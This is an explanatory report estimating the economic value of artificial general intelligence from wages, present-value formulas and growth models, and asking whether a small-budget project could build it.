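# The economic value of AGI and whether a project's funding decides its success

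## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do for pay, at least as well as they do. Labour income is roughly half of world output, so a machine that could take over even part of people's paid work would plausibly be worth trillions of dollars a year. Could a team with a few million dollars build AGI?

Many people who follow the field think a project with little money cannot reach AGI, or cannot reach it first. They reason that AGI's economic value attracts very large budgets, so a team with a few million dollars has to compete with firms that spend a hundred times as much or more. This report calls that reasoning the small-budget argument. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) put the cost of that year's leading AI systems in the hundreds of millions of dollars and approaching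 a billion. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a similar argument to its leaders in a 2018 email.

The argument has an obvious gap, because a thing's value limits how much it makes sense to spend on it but does not determine how much it costs to make. Whether the gap can be closed depends on several questions of economics and history, and on the definition of AGI.

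### Definitions of AGI, and the place of physical work

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to the economy only loosely. One could measure "most" by the number of occupations, hours or wages, and the results would differ because surgeons, for example, earn far more per hour than cleaners. The definition also leaves open whether work includes physical jobs such as driving, nursing or laying bricks. Readers may therefore disagree about whether software alone could qualify as AGI or whether capable robots are needed too.

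OpenAI has also used the term "AGI" more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Nobody can put a dollar value on such systems without assuming which paid tasks they could do. Altman (2026) kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles*, written as OpenAI's chief executive, but did not define the term.

Economists need a more exact definition because they want to put AGI into an equation, but they also waver on whether it includes physical tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) defined AGI in the abstract as AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform, but in the introduction they included only cognitive tasks. Their main model deals with cognitive tasks, and an extension adds physical ones. They treated the two as closely related because physical tasks can also take a machine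 a great deal of computation, even when they feel effortless to a person, as walking over rough ground does. A shortage of computing power therefore holds back robots as well as software.

Korinek, writing alone later the same year, defined AGI by intellectual tasks only and brought in physical work through a separate assumption, that robots could do any physical job soon after AGI arrived. He conceded in a footnote that such robots would probably take more than five years, and expected AGI to design them if people had not managed it first. A good deal rests on that assumption. His equation for an economy with AGI is

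Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K ordinary capital, L human labour and M machines, meaning both computing power and robots. Because M simply adds to L, another machine is as good as another worker and labour stops being scarce. Without the robots, M can stand in for office workers and programmers but not for builders, and the sum no longer holds.

The crudest way to estimate AGI's value is to add up the wages of everyone it could replace. If half of all wages paid for cognitive work (a round number, for illustration), the narrower definition would give half the value. But cognitive and other work depend on each other. Economists describe the degree of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Korinek and Suh generally assume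 that the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

In a toy economy where cognitive work C and physical work P carry equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, output is 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P). With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Multiplying cognitive work by ten raises output to about 1.8, and making it unlimited raises output only to 2, because physical work stays fixed. Multiplying both by ten raises output tenfold. A higher elasticity would raise the ceiling and a lower one would reduce it, so these numbers are not a forecast. The example does show that the choice of definition can change the estimate by far more than a factor of two.

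The narrow, cognitive definition of AGI still leaves plenty of value. Doubling world output would add more than $100 trillion a year. This definition also gives a more cautious estimate of AGI's value because it excludes the value of robots that somebody would still have to build and pay for.

### Four economic terms

World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. The fund's October forecasts put the 2026 figure above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). These figures convert each country's output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the April projection for 2026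 is $222.8 trillion. The larger figure is a better guide to living standards, but the smaller one is the right base for budgets and profits because a developer has to buy chips and repay investors at market rates.

The labour share is the part of output that goes to workers. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the International Labour Organization (ILO) counts wages and benefits, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work. Leaving out the self-employed would miss many farmers and traders in poor countries. The share has been falling. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that labour income grew by 53 per cent over the period the ILO examined, five percentage points less than productivity, and that the ILO warned generative AI could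 lower labour's share further. If AGI is valued by the wages it could replace, AI may therefore shrink the base for that estimate before AGI arrives.

Present value is what a stream of future income is worth today, discounted at a yearly rate. The IMF projects world output of $158.4 trillion for 2031. One per cent of that is $1.58 trillion, which is worth about $1.24 trillion in 2026 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and about $0.98 trillion at 10 per cent.

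The capture share is the fraction of the value a technology creates that its developer keeps as profit. Customers get much of the rest through lower prices, and competitors, suppliers and governments also get some. Suppose AGI added a tenth to world output, or about $12.8 trillion a year at the 2026 level. Its developer would make $128 billion a year in profit with a capture share of 1 per cent, and $1.28 trillion with a share of 10 per cent.

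### From value to success in five steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning behind the small-budget argument has five links:

1. Value: AGI would be worth a large share of world output.
2. Capture: whoever develops it could keep enough of that value to earn an enormous profit.
3. Funding: investors who expect the profit will supply very large budgets before AGI exists.
4. What funding buys: the money pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers, and these bring AGI closer.
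5. Success: a project that cannot pay for them fails.

If AGI has a present value of V, its developer would capture a share s of that value, and a given project has a probability p of being that developer, then a risk-neutral investor would put up to p × s × V into the project. With V at $20 trillion, s at 5 per cent and p at 10 per cent, the most that investor would put in is $100 billion. Halving any one of the three would halve that amount.

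The value AGI creates can differ from the value its developer captures. Korinek and Suh expect that computing power could earn very high returns in the early years of AGI and then, once enough of it exists, no more than any other kind of capital. In that case, AGI could enrich the world for a century but its developer for only a decade. A project can also get funding without capturing much value, because profit is not the only reason people fund AI. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was still relatively small, and attributed this to a belief in universal prosperity. Investors may not share that motive, but a government or a rich believer could still fund a project that would be unprofitable by the arithmetic above.

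Whether funding decides a project's success is a separate question from how much AGI would be worth. Large profits and budgets show only what well-funded projects can afford, and do not rule out a cheap route to AGI. Ruling one out would require evidence about how progress in AI depends on money and how often inexpensive projects have beaten expensive ones.

It also matters when one measures the budget. A group that starts with a few million dollars, shows a striking result and then raises billions was a small project when it had its idea and a large one when it succeeded. OpenAI expected something similar. Its charter anticipated a need for "substantial resources", and by 2026 Altman was describing the company as a much larger force in the world than it had been a few years before. Large budgets can therefore be a result of progress as well as a cause, which makes it hard to interpret the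 fact that leading developers are rich.

Every small team relies on published research, free software and chips whose development others paid for. If the leading developers publish less, small teams have to discover more at their own expense. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future.

### Reaching AGI, reaching it first, keeping a lead

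"A small project cannot succeed" can mean that it cannot reach AGI at all, that it cannot reach AGI first, or that it could not keep a lead if it had one. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that a small project cannot reach AGI at all is about minimum cost, and if true, it would hold even without competitors. But the minimum depends on the date. Korinek cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, improves about 2.5-fold a year, and notes that chips have roughly doubled in efficiency every two years. Together these cut the cost of reaching a given level by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that pace, a system that costs $300 million to train today would cost $3 million in less than four years. This calculation favors small projects because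 it assumes that past rates continue and that the better methods become public, and it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Even so, a budget that is far too small one year may be enough a few years later.

The claim that a small project cannot reach AGI first is about a race, and it can be true even if the claim about minimum cost is false. In the example just given, the small team reaches AGI, but three or four years after a rival that paid the full price. In a race, rivals' budgets matter directly, and so the value of AGI does too. To win, a small team would need an idea that its rivals lack and that saves enough to make up for the difference in funding.

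A team with few chips that reaches AGI first through a brilliant method might not stay ahead. In Korinek's equation, output rises with M, the quantity of machines, and such a team can add little to M. A rival with large data centres that learned the method could soon use it on a much larger scale. But an AGI could also do AI research, and Korinek writes that automating research could significantly speed up the creation of better systems, so a lead of a few months might grow. Running thousands of artificial researchers also takes computing power, however, so richer projects would still have an advantage.

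OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No one knows whether OpenAI would keep this promise with trillions of dollars at stake. If it did, a project could lead with very little money of its own.

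### What depends on the answer

If AGI takes billions of dollars, only some large companies and governments can build it, and a regulator could keep a list of them. If a few million is enough, the candidates include university groups and start-ups in many countries, and an inspector who looks only for giant data centres will miss them. The cost also affects how power is distributed. Altman preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. To achieve this, he proposed wide access to AI systems and a huge build-out of infrastructure, which would let many people use AGI but could still leave very few able to build it.

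Korinek lists financial markets among the signs that AGI may be approaching: growing investment in AI, rising share prices for companies that stand to gain, and perhaps higher interest rates as people come to expect faster growth. He adds that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. They reflect what investors believe, and many investors can be wrong at once. How much investment reveals about the date of AGI also depends partly on the small-budget argument. If AGI requires enormous sums, a collapse in investment would be good reason to expect it later, but if AGI can be built cheaply, a project too small to appear in the investment figures could still build it after a collapse.

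## Estimating the value from wages and present value

The simplest estimate of AGI's annual value is the world wage bill, which is world output multiplied by the labour share.

### The world wage bill

Labour's share of world output fell from 53.0 per cent in 2014 to 52.4 per cent in 2024, according to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025). Applying the 2024 share to Voronoi's figure of $128 trillion for world output in 2026 gives a wage bill of about $67 trillion.

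This number is approximate. Our World in Data labels the labour-share series as modelled estimates, and statisticians have to estimate the labour income of the self-employed, who make up almost half of the world's workforce. The ILO also adds up labour income at purchasing power parity, which gives poor countries more weight than market exchange rates do. An error of a few percentage points would change the wage bill by several trillion dollars, but it would still be about half of world output.

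AI sellers also could not capture a good part of the $67 trillion. More than 2 billion people, or 57.8 per cent of all workers, had informal jobs in 2024. A smallholder's or street trader's labour income counts towards the wage bill, but there is often no employer who could buy software instead of paying it.

A narrower estimate includes only cognitive work, with jobs that people can do entirely from home as a rough stand-in. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, estimates that these jobs pay 46 per cent of US wages. If the same were true everywhere, remote jobs would pay about $31 trillion a year, or 24 per cent of world output. That is probably too high, because farming, building and market trading provide more of the income in poorer countries. Remote jobs in the United States alone would pay about $8 trillion, or 6 per cent of world output, if the US labour share is close to the world's.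 The true world figure for remote work should lie between these two estimates. Cognitive work as a whole is worth more than remote work, because many jobs that must be done in person, such as surgery and teaching, also involve a lot of thinking.

The ILO's figures on exposure to generative AI give a lower estimate. The ILO puts 7.5 per cent of workers in jobs with high exposure, where generative AI could automate most tasks, and another 16.3 per cent in jobs with medium exposure. If these workers earned average pay, their wages would total 12.5 per cent of world output. Those in high-exposure jobs probably earn more than average, because many of these jobs are skilled. These figures are for the generative AI of 2025, and AGI would by definition be able to do much more.

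| Wages AI could replace | Share of world output | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All labour income | 52% | $67 trillion |
| Remote jobs, if the US share held worldwide | 24% | $31 trillion |
| Jobs with medium or high exposure to generative AI | 12.5% | $16 trillion |
| Jobs with high exposure only | 4% | $5 trillion |

### From a yearly gain to a present value

AGI would keep producing year after year, so its total value is the present value of a long stream of gains. Suppose the gain is G next year and grows at a rate g every year after that, and the discount rate is r. Then

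PV = G/(1 + r) + G(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + G(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it. If r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the whole series adds up to

PV = G / (r − g)

A gain of $57.5 trillion a year, for example, is about 45 per cent of world output in 2026. If r − g is 5 per cent, its present value is $1,150 trillion, or about nine years of world output. If r − g is 3 per cent, its present value is about $1,900 trillion, which is two thirds higher. Reasonable people disagree about r − g by more than these two percentage points.

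The interest rate on government bonds is too low to use for r if the gain from AGI grows in line with world output. The IMF assumes that ten-year US government bonds will yield 4.0 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027, but its projections imply that world output will grow by about 4.6 per cent a year in current dollars between 2026 and 2031. With these figures, r − g would be negative and the sum would be infinite.

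This absurd result comes from discounting a very risky gain at a nearly risk-free interest rate. AGI may arrive late or never, and nobody knows how governments would tax or restrict it, so an investor would want a much higher return than a bond pays. If growth is 4.6 per cent, a gap of 5 percentage points between the discount rate and growth means a discount rate of 9.6 per cent. The two rates must also both include inflation or both exclude it, because subtracting real growth from a nominal discount rate makes the gap too wide and the value too low.

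AGI could change both g and r. Faster growth would increase g and so the present value, but Korinek thinks interest rates might rise with it, which would increase r and reduce the present value. Today's gap between r and g is therefore a poor guide to the gap after AGI.

A low discount rate also puts more of the value in the distant future. With r at 7 per cent and g at 2 per cent, 38 per cent of the present value comes from the first ten years and 9 per cent from after year 50. With r at 5 per cent and the same g, these shares are 25 per cent and 23 per cent. A developer whose advantage lasted ten years could draw on only the share from the first ten years.

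The formula also assumes that the gain starts next year. If AGI arrives T years later, the present value must be divided by (1 + r)^T. At 7 per cent, a ten-year delay reduces the present value from $1,150 trillion to about $585 trillion.

### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the value of human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion, much more than the estimate based on the wage bill. He reasons that such AI could raise everyone in the world to the living standards of a rich country.

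A short calculation reproduces the figure. World output averaged about $74 trillion a year between 2008 and 2017, according to the IMF. A tenfold rise from $75 trillion would add $675 trillion a year. Dividing that by a 5 per cent discount rate, with no further growth, gives $13,500 trillion. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Russell, gives a later figure of $15 quadrillion, which would need a gain of $750 trillion a year at the same discount rate. A tenfold rise from 2026 output would be worth about $23 quadrillion, so the later figure is not simply the earlier one updated for growth in world output.

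A tenfold rise is more than the goal requires. The United States produces $32.6 trillion a year with about 340 million people, or roughly $96,000 per person. If all 8.3 billion people in the world produced as much, world output would be about $797 trillion, a little over six times its 2026 level at market exchange rates and about 3.6 times at purchasing power parity. But the world economy has grown so much since the book came out that the dollar value hardly changes. The gain would be $669 trillion a year at market rates or $574 trillion at purchasing power parity. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the present value would be $13.4 quadrillion or $11.5 quadrillion, respectively. Russell's figure is therefore a fair estimate of what American incomes for everyone would be worth if they arrived next year and lasted forever.

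Gains this large could not arrive next year. Even a tenfold rise in world output over 30 years would take growth of 8 per cent a year, and Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF expects global growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. If the $675 trillion built up in equal steps over 30 years, its present value would be about $7.3 quadrillion instead of $13.5 quadrillion. If it also started building up ten years later, the present value would be about $4.5 quadrillion.

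The world would also get richer without AGI. At 3 per cent a year, output grows tenfold in about 78 years, so some of the gain in Russell's estimate would come anyway. Suppose AGI multiplied output by ten at once and never raised it again, and the rest of the world's progress caught up after 78 years. Counting only the difference between output with and without AGI gives about $11.7 quadrillion. The reduction is small because, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar 78 years away is worth about two cents today.

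The choice of discount rate makes a larger difference. At 10 per cent, the $675 trillion a year is worth $6.75 quadrillion. If the discount rate stays at 5 per cent but the gain grows by 2 per cent a year, the present value is $22.5 quadrillion.

Physical limits could reduce the estimate the most. Rich-country living standards require houses, vehicles, food and electricity as well as software. In the toy economy described earlier, where cognitive and physical work depend heavily on each other, unlimited cognitive work only doubled output. Doubling an output of $75 trillion would be worth $1.5 quadrillion at a 5 per cent discount rate, a ninth of Russell's figure. Robots could remove much of that bottleneck, but supplying the metals, factories and power plants they need would take time.

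The 2026 war in the Middle East is a small example of such limits. It kept oil above $100 a barrel, and a deputy research director at the IMF told Reuters that world growth would have fallen to 2.5 per cent if countries had not drawn on reserves, found other suppliers and used less oil. People can partly work around a shortage, but doing so runs down reserves. An economy ten times as large would need a lasting increase in supply. It also couldn't produce more of some of the things rich people buy, such as land in a particular city.

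Most of the gain in Russell's scenario would go to people who are now poor. An extra dollar improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, so the benefit to humanity could be greater than the dollar figure suggests. But poor people can pay less for AI, which makes the estimate a worse guide to what a company could earn. The estimate may therefore overstate the pull of what Russell, according to Shortform, calls a "quadrillion dollar magnet" for developers.

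### Why the wage bill is not the value

BlueDot writes that AI companies could capture almost half of current wages in developed countries. This estimate treats the wages AI replaces as income for the companies that sell it. The wages replaced, the companies' income, the output AI adds to the economy, and the benefit to its users are separate amounts that can differ widely.

Suppose a company pays 100 bookkeepers a total of $5 million a year and replaces them with AI software that costs $500,000 a year. If the bookkeepers never work again, the company has the same books as before and the world produces nothing extra. The bookkeepers lose $5 million, the software seller receives $500,000, and the company and its customers gain the remaining $4.5 million. The software has only moved income from one group to another, so the wage bill overstates its value by the whole amount, apart from whatever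 the bookkeepers' free time is worth to them.

If all 100 find other jobs and each produces $40,000 worth of goods or services, output rises by $4 million, less the cost of the software's chips and electricity. The wage bill still overstates the gain, but by much less. How quickly people find new work therefore affects the value of AGI, and they may not find it quickly. The ILO estimates that 407 million people who wanted a job in 2025 did not have one. AGI would also make it harder to find new work than earlier machines did, since it could do the new cognitive jobs too.

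Additional machine labour raises the estimate. Once software can do a bookkeeper's job, it can do it for millions of small businesses that never had a bookkeeper. BlueDot's example is an experienced software engineer, whom no company can hire at the minimum wage today but whose work an AI might do at that price. This extra labour would produce new output that today's wage bill doesn't reflect. The effect is very large in Korinek's model, because people can build more machines without limit and technology also advances faster, so output keeps growing faster than before. Growth models differ on how much bottlenecks would reduce this effect, but it is the main reason AGI could be worth more than all the wages in the world.

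When AGI makes labour abundant, output rises but the price of work falls. Korinek compares labour today with land before the Industrial Revolution, when land was the scarce input and far more valuable in relative terms than it is now. Labour then became the bottleneck, and wages in advanced countries rose about 20-fold along with output. Once machines remove that bottleneck, an hour of work costs no more than running a machine for the equivalent time. Multiplying the hours AGI could work by today's wages would therefore overstate the value of that work, because today's wages reflect scarce labour.

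How much sellers earn after such a fall in price depends on how many more hours of work their customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. It is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level and the elasticity is a constant e, revenue becomes p^(1 − e) times what it was. Suppose people spend $1 trillion a year on some kind of work and AI cuts its price by 99 per cent:

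| Price elasticity of demand | Hours of work bought | Sellers' revenue | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as many | $0.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 1 | 100 times as many | $1 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | $10 trillion | $18 trillion |

The benefit to users is how much the fall in price increases the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The table is only an illustration, because real elasticities are unlikely to stay constant over such a large fall in price. But in every row users gain more than sellers take in, and in the top row they gain 18 times as much.

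In that case, users gain $1.8 trillion and workers lose $1 trillion in wages. If those workers find no other work, the world is only $0.8 trillion better off. Any new work they find adds to that. A developer that had based its budget on the $1 trillion of wages would find that the whole industry's revenue was $100 billion, before paying for chips and electricity.

The same distinction helps explain why estimates of AI's value vary so widely. BlueDot cites the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or 2 to 3.4 per cent of output in 2026. That is far below even the $31 trillion for remote jobs, partly because the McKinsey estimate is for limited tools rather than AI that could do whole jobs, and partly because it measures an addition to output rather than a sum of wages.

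## What growth models say AGI would add to output

Wages measure what people earn today, but AGI would change how the economy produces things. Economists study such changes with task models, in which output comes from many tasks that people or machines can do, and AI makes some of those tasks cheaper. A hospital, for example, needs to read scans, draw blood, order supplies and clean the wards. If AI reads the scans for almost nothing, the hospital still has to pay for the other tasks.

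### Acemoglu's low estimate

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for 10 per cent of all costs in the economy, and AI makes them 20 per cent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 2 per cent less, and the workers and machines it saves can produce roughly 2 per cent more. As a formula,

gain in productivity ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used it to estimate the effect of AI on the US economy over ten years.

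*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, assumed AI would affect only about 5 per cent of output within ten years. It gives the resulting productivity gain as 0.71 per cent over the decade, a figure from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. Together, these numbers imply an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on the affected output. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his published estimate for GDP, a rise of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms that become more productive also tend to invest more. The same percentage rise worldwide would be worth $1.4 trillion to $2 trillion a year at 2026 output.

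The estimate is low mainly because Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard ones. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has clear steps and a result anyone can check. Success at a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, depends on a lot of context and may not show for years. He expects AI to do little more than imitate average human performance on hard tasks. Workers who lose easy tasks would move into health care, education and the skilled trades, where AI would help them less.

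Other economists get larger numbers from the same kind of calculation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. Over ten years the gain comes to about 7 per cent, which would follow if AI affected 20 per cent of costs and reduced them by 35 per cent, neither of which seems extreme.

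Acemoglu modelled ten years of partial automation, so his estimate doesn't measure what AGI would be worth. AGI would by definition do the hard cognitive tasks too. His formula also works only for small changes. When AI makes a large share of tasks nearly free, the gain depends on how much production still requires the other tasks.

### How scarce tasks limit the gain

Give the toy economy described earlier many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly across them, and keep the elasticity of substitution at 0.5. Its output is

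Y = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is how much of each task the economy gets done. At the start y is 1 for every task, so output is 1. Now suppose half of the tasks become free. The economy can do as much of them as it likes, so 1/y falls to zero for those tasks. If the workers who used to do them stay idle, the average of 1/y is 0.5 and output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks, y rises to 2 there, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples.

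For a share f of tasks made free and an elasticity of σ, output rises by a factor of

- [1/(1 − f)]^(σ/(1 − σ)) if the displaced workers stay idle
- [1/(1 − f)]^(1/(1 − σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
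| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, and much of it depends on people moving into the work that remains. Workers could not switch jobs as easily as the formula assumes. An accountant needs years of training to become an electrician, and electricians also need tools, cables and buildings to work on.

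Jones and Tonetti apply the formula for idle workers to the US economy. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They then suppose that AI does an unlimited amount of all cognitive work, which they take to account for half of labour income and so a third of GDP. GDP then rises by 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 per cent at 0.5, and it more than triples at 0.75.

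An 18 per cent rise in world output would be worth about $23 trillion a year, somewhat less than the estimated $31 trillion in wages for remote jobs. But Jones and Tonetti hold the rest of the economy fixed in this exercise, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved into manual work and became as productive as the people already there, the same assumptions would give a gain of about 48 per cent, or $61 trillion. The gain from cognitive AGI without robots could be anywhere between these figures, even if the elasticity of 0.3 is right. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy anything like this one. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour as a whole.

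### Weak links and the speed of growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his version after the rubber O-ring whose failure was enough on its own to destroy the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones's main historical evidence is that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing that rate for long, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

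Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between then and 2023. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The firm gains nothing at the moment it switches, but it gains later because machines keep improving faster than people do. Steady growth of 2 per cent may therefore have required a steady supply of inventions as important as the electric motor.

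The estimate depends on the past rate of automation, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what they measured, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

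They then use these results to simulate the future. In their model, output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this raises output again. If machines improve as fast as they have across US business since 1950, growth in income per person rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are tasks that only people can ever do. Real growth would reach some physical limit before becoming infinite, so at that point the model no longer describes a possible economy.

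A single number, Φ, measures how strongly ideas, machines and output reinforce each other in the model. If Φ is below 1 and some labour always remains necessary, though for an ever smaller share of tasks, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For US business as a whole Φ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1 per cent the formula gives 19 per cent a year, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. With Φ at 0.90 the result would be 9 per cent, and with 0.98 it would be 49 per cent. For the computer industry Φ is 2.06, and above 1 growth accelerates without settling. Small errors in the historical data can therefore make an enormous difference to the distant future but hardly any to the next few decades.

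Labour's share of income depends on the tasks that machines never learn to do. If machines can eventually do everything, the share falls to zero. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, AI could do nearly all the work, but labour's share still eventually rises towards 100 per cent, because machine work becomes so cheap that people spend almost all their money on human work. In an intermediate case, labour keeps about 64 per cent.

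Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary, and drafts have differed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from the paper in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) described a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks even this is too slow and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he expects earlier automation.

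Some of this disagreement is about research. If AI could speed up research a hundredfold, it might remove the other weak links quickly. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that research has weak links of its own. He treats a research project as a set of tasks and asks how much faster it would progress on a fixed budget if AI did some of them. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, his result simplifies to

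speed-up = 1 / [γ/√C + (1 − γ)]²

where γ is the share of research tasks AI does and C is how many times more work a dollar buys from AI than from a person. If AI does half the tasks and is 10 times as cost-effective as people, research goes 2.3 times as fast. Making AI 100 times as cost-effective raises this to 3.3, and no improvement can take it past 4. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 100.

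A more intelligent AI helps much less than one that can do more kinds of research work. In drug development, for instance, AI could propose a thousand promising compounds in an afternoon, but people would still have to test them on cells, animals and patients. Mathematics and much of software have fewer steps like these, so AI could speed them up far more.

### What happens when machines can do everything

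Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an influential model of AI and growth in 2019. According to Jones and Tonetti, the model assumes a fixed path for the spread of automation and constant productivity for machines and workers at each task. Bottlenecks can hold growth back as long as people remain essential, but growth can become explosive once AI does all the work of making goods and ideas.

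Growth can become explosive because the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. Suppose growth is 2 per cent a year today and rises in proportion to output. Output doubles in 25 years, doubles again in another 12.5 years and doubles a third time in just over 6 more. After 50 years the formula gives infinite output. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, each doubling of output brings a smaller increase in growth, and the explosion may not happen. Jones and Tonetti list several other models that raise the possibility of explosive growth, including one that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025.

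Korinek and Suh ask how soon machines could do every task. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. Machines will eventually be able to do every task if the difficulty of human tasks has an upper bound, perhaps because the human brain can do only so much computation. Otherwise, some work always remains for people.

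In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, task complexity has no upper bound, and output and wages grow much as they have in rich countries over the past century. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after 5 years. They find that growth in these scenarios is about ten times as fast as in business as usual, especially in the five-year scenario. Shenk puts the highest growth rate in Korinek's scenarios at 18 per cent a year.

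Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios because an additional machine is then as good as an additional worker, as in Korinek's equation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, labour's share of income then equals the share of the work that people do. If machines do three times as much work as people, the labour share is 25 per cent, and if they do 99 times as much, it is 1 per cent.

Wages can also collapse earlier if automation outruns investment in machines, because too many people then compete for the remaining tasks. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large group of jobs but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages fall at first, then recover as the economy builds enough machines to make workers scarce again. They also show that a fixed supply of minerals or another resource could halt growth while wages still collapse. Societies could keep wages up by reserving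 some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their jobs. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace both workers and researchers, and firms can make more of these systems by buying computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. For example, one AI agent could do the work of from one to ten people, and investment in computing hardware ranged from 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP.

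GDP grows by an average of 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. By 2045 Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. But a few extreme simulations account for much of that difference. The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6 per cent, which over 20 years would make its economy only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

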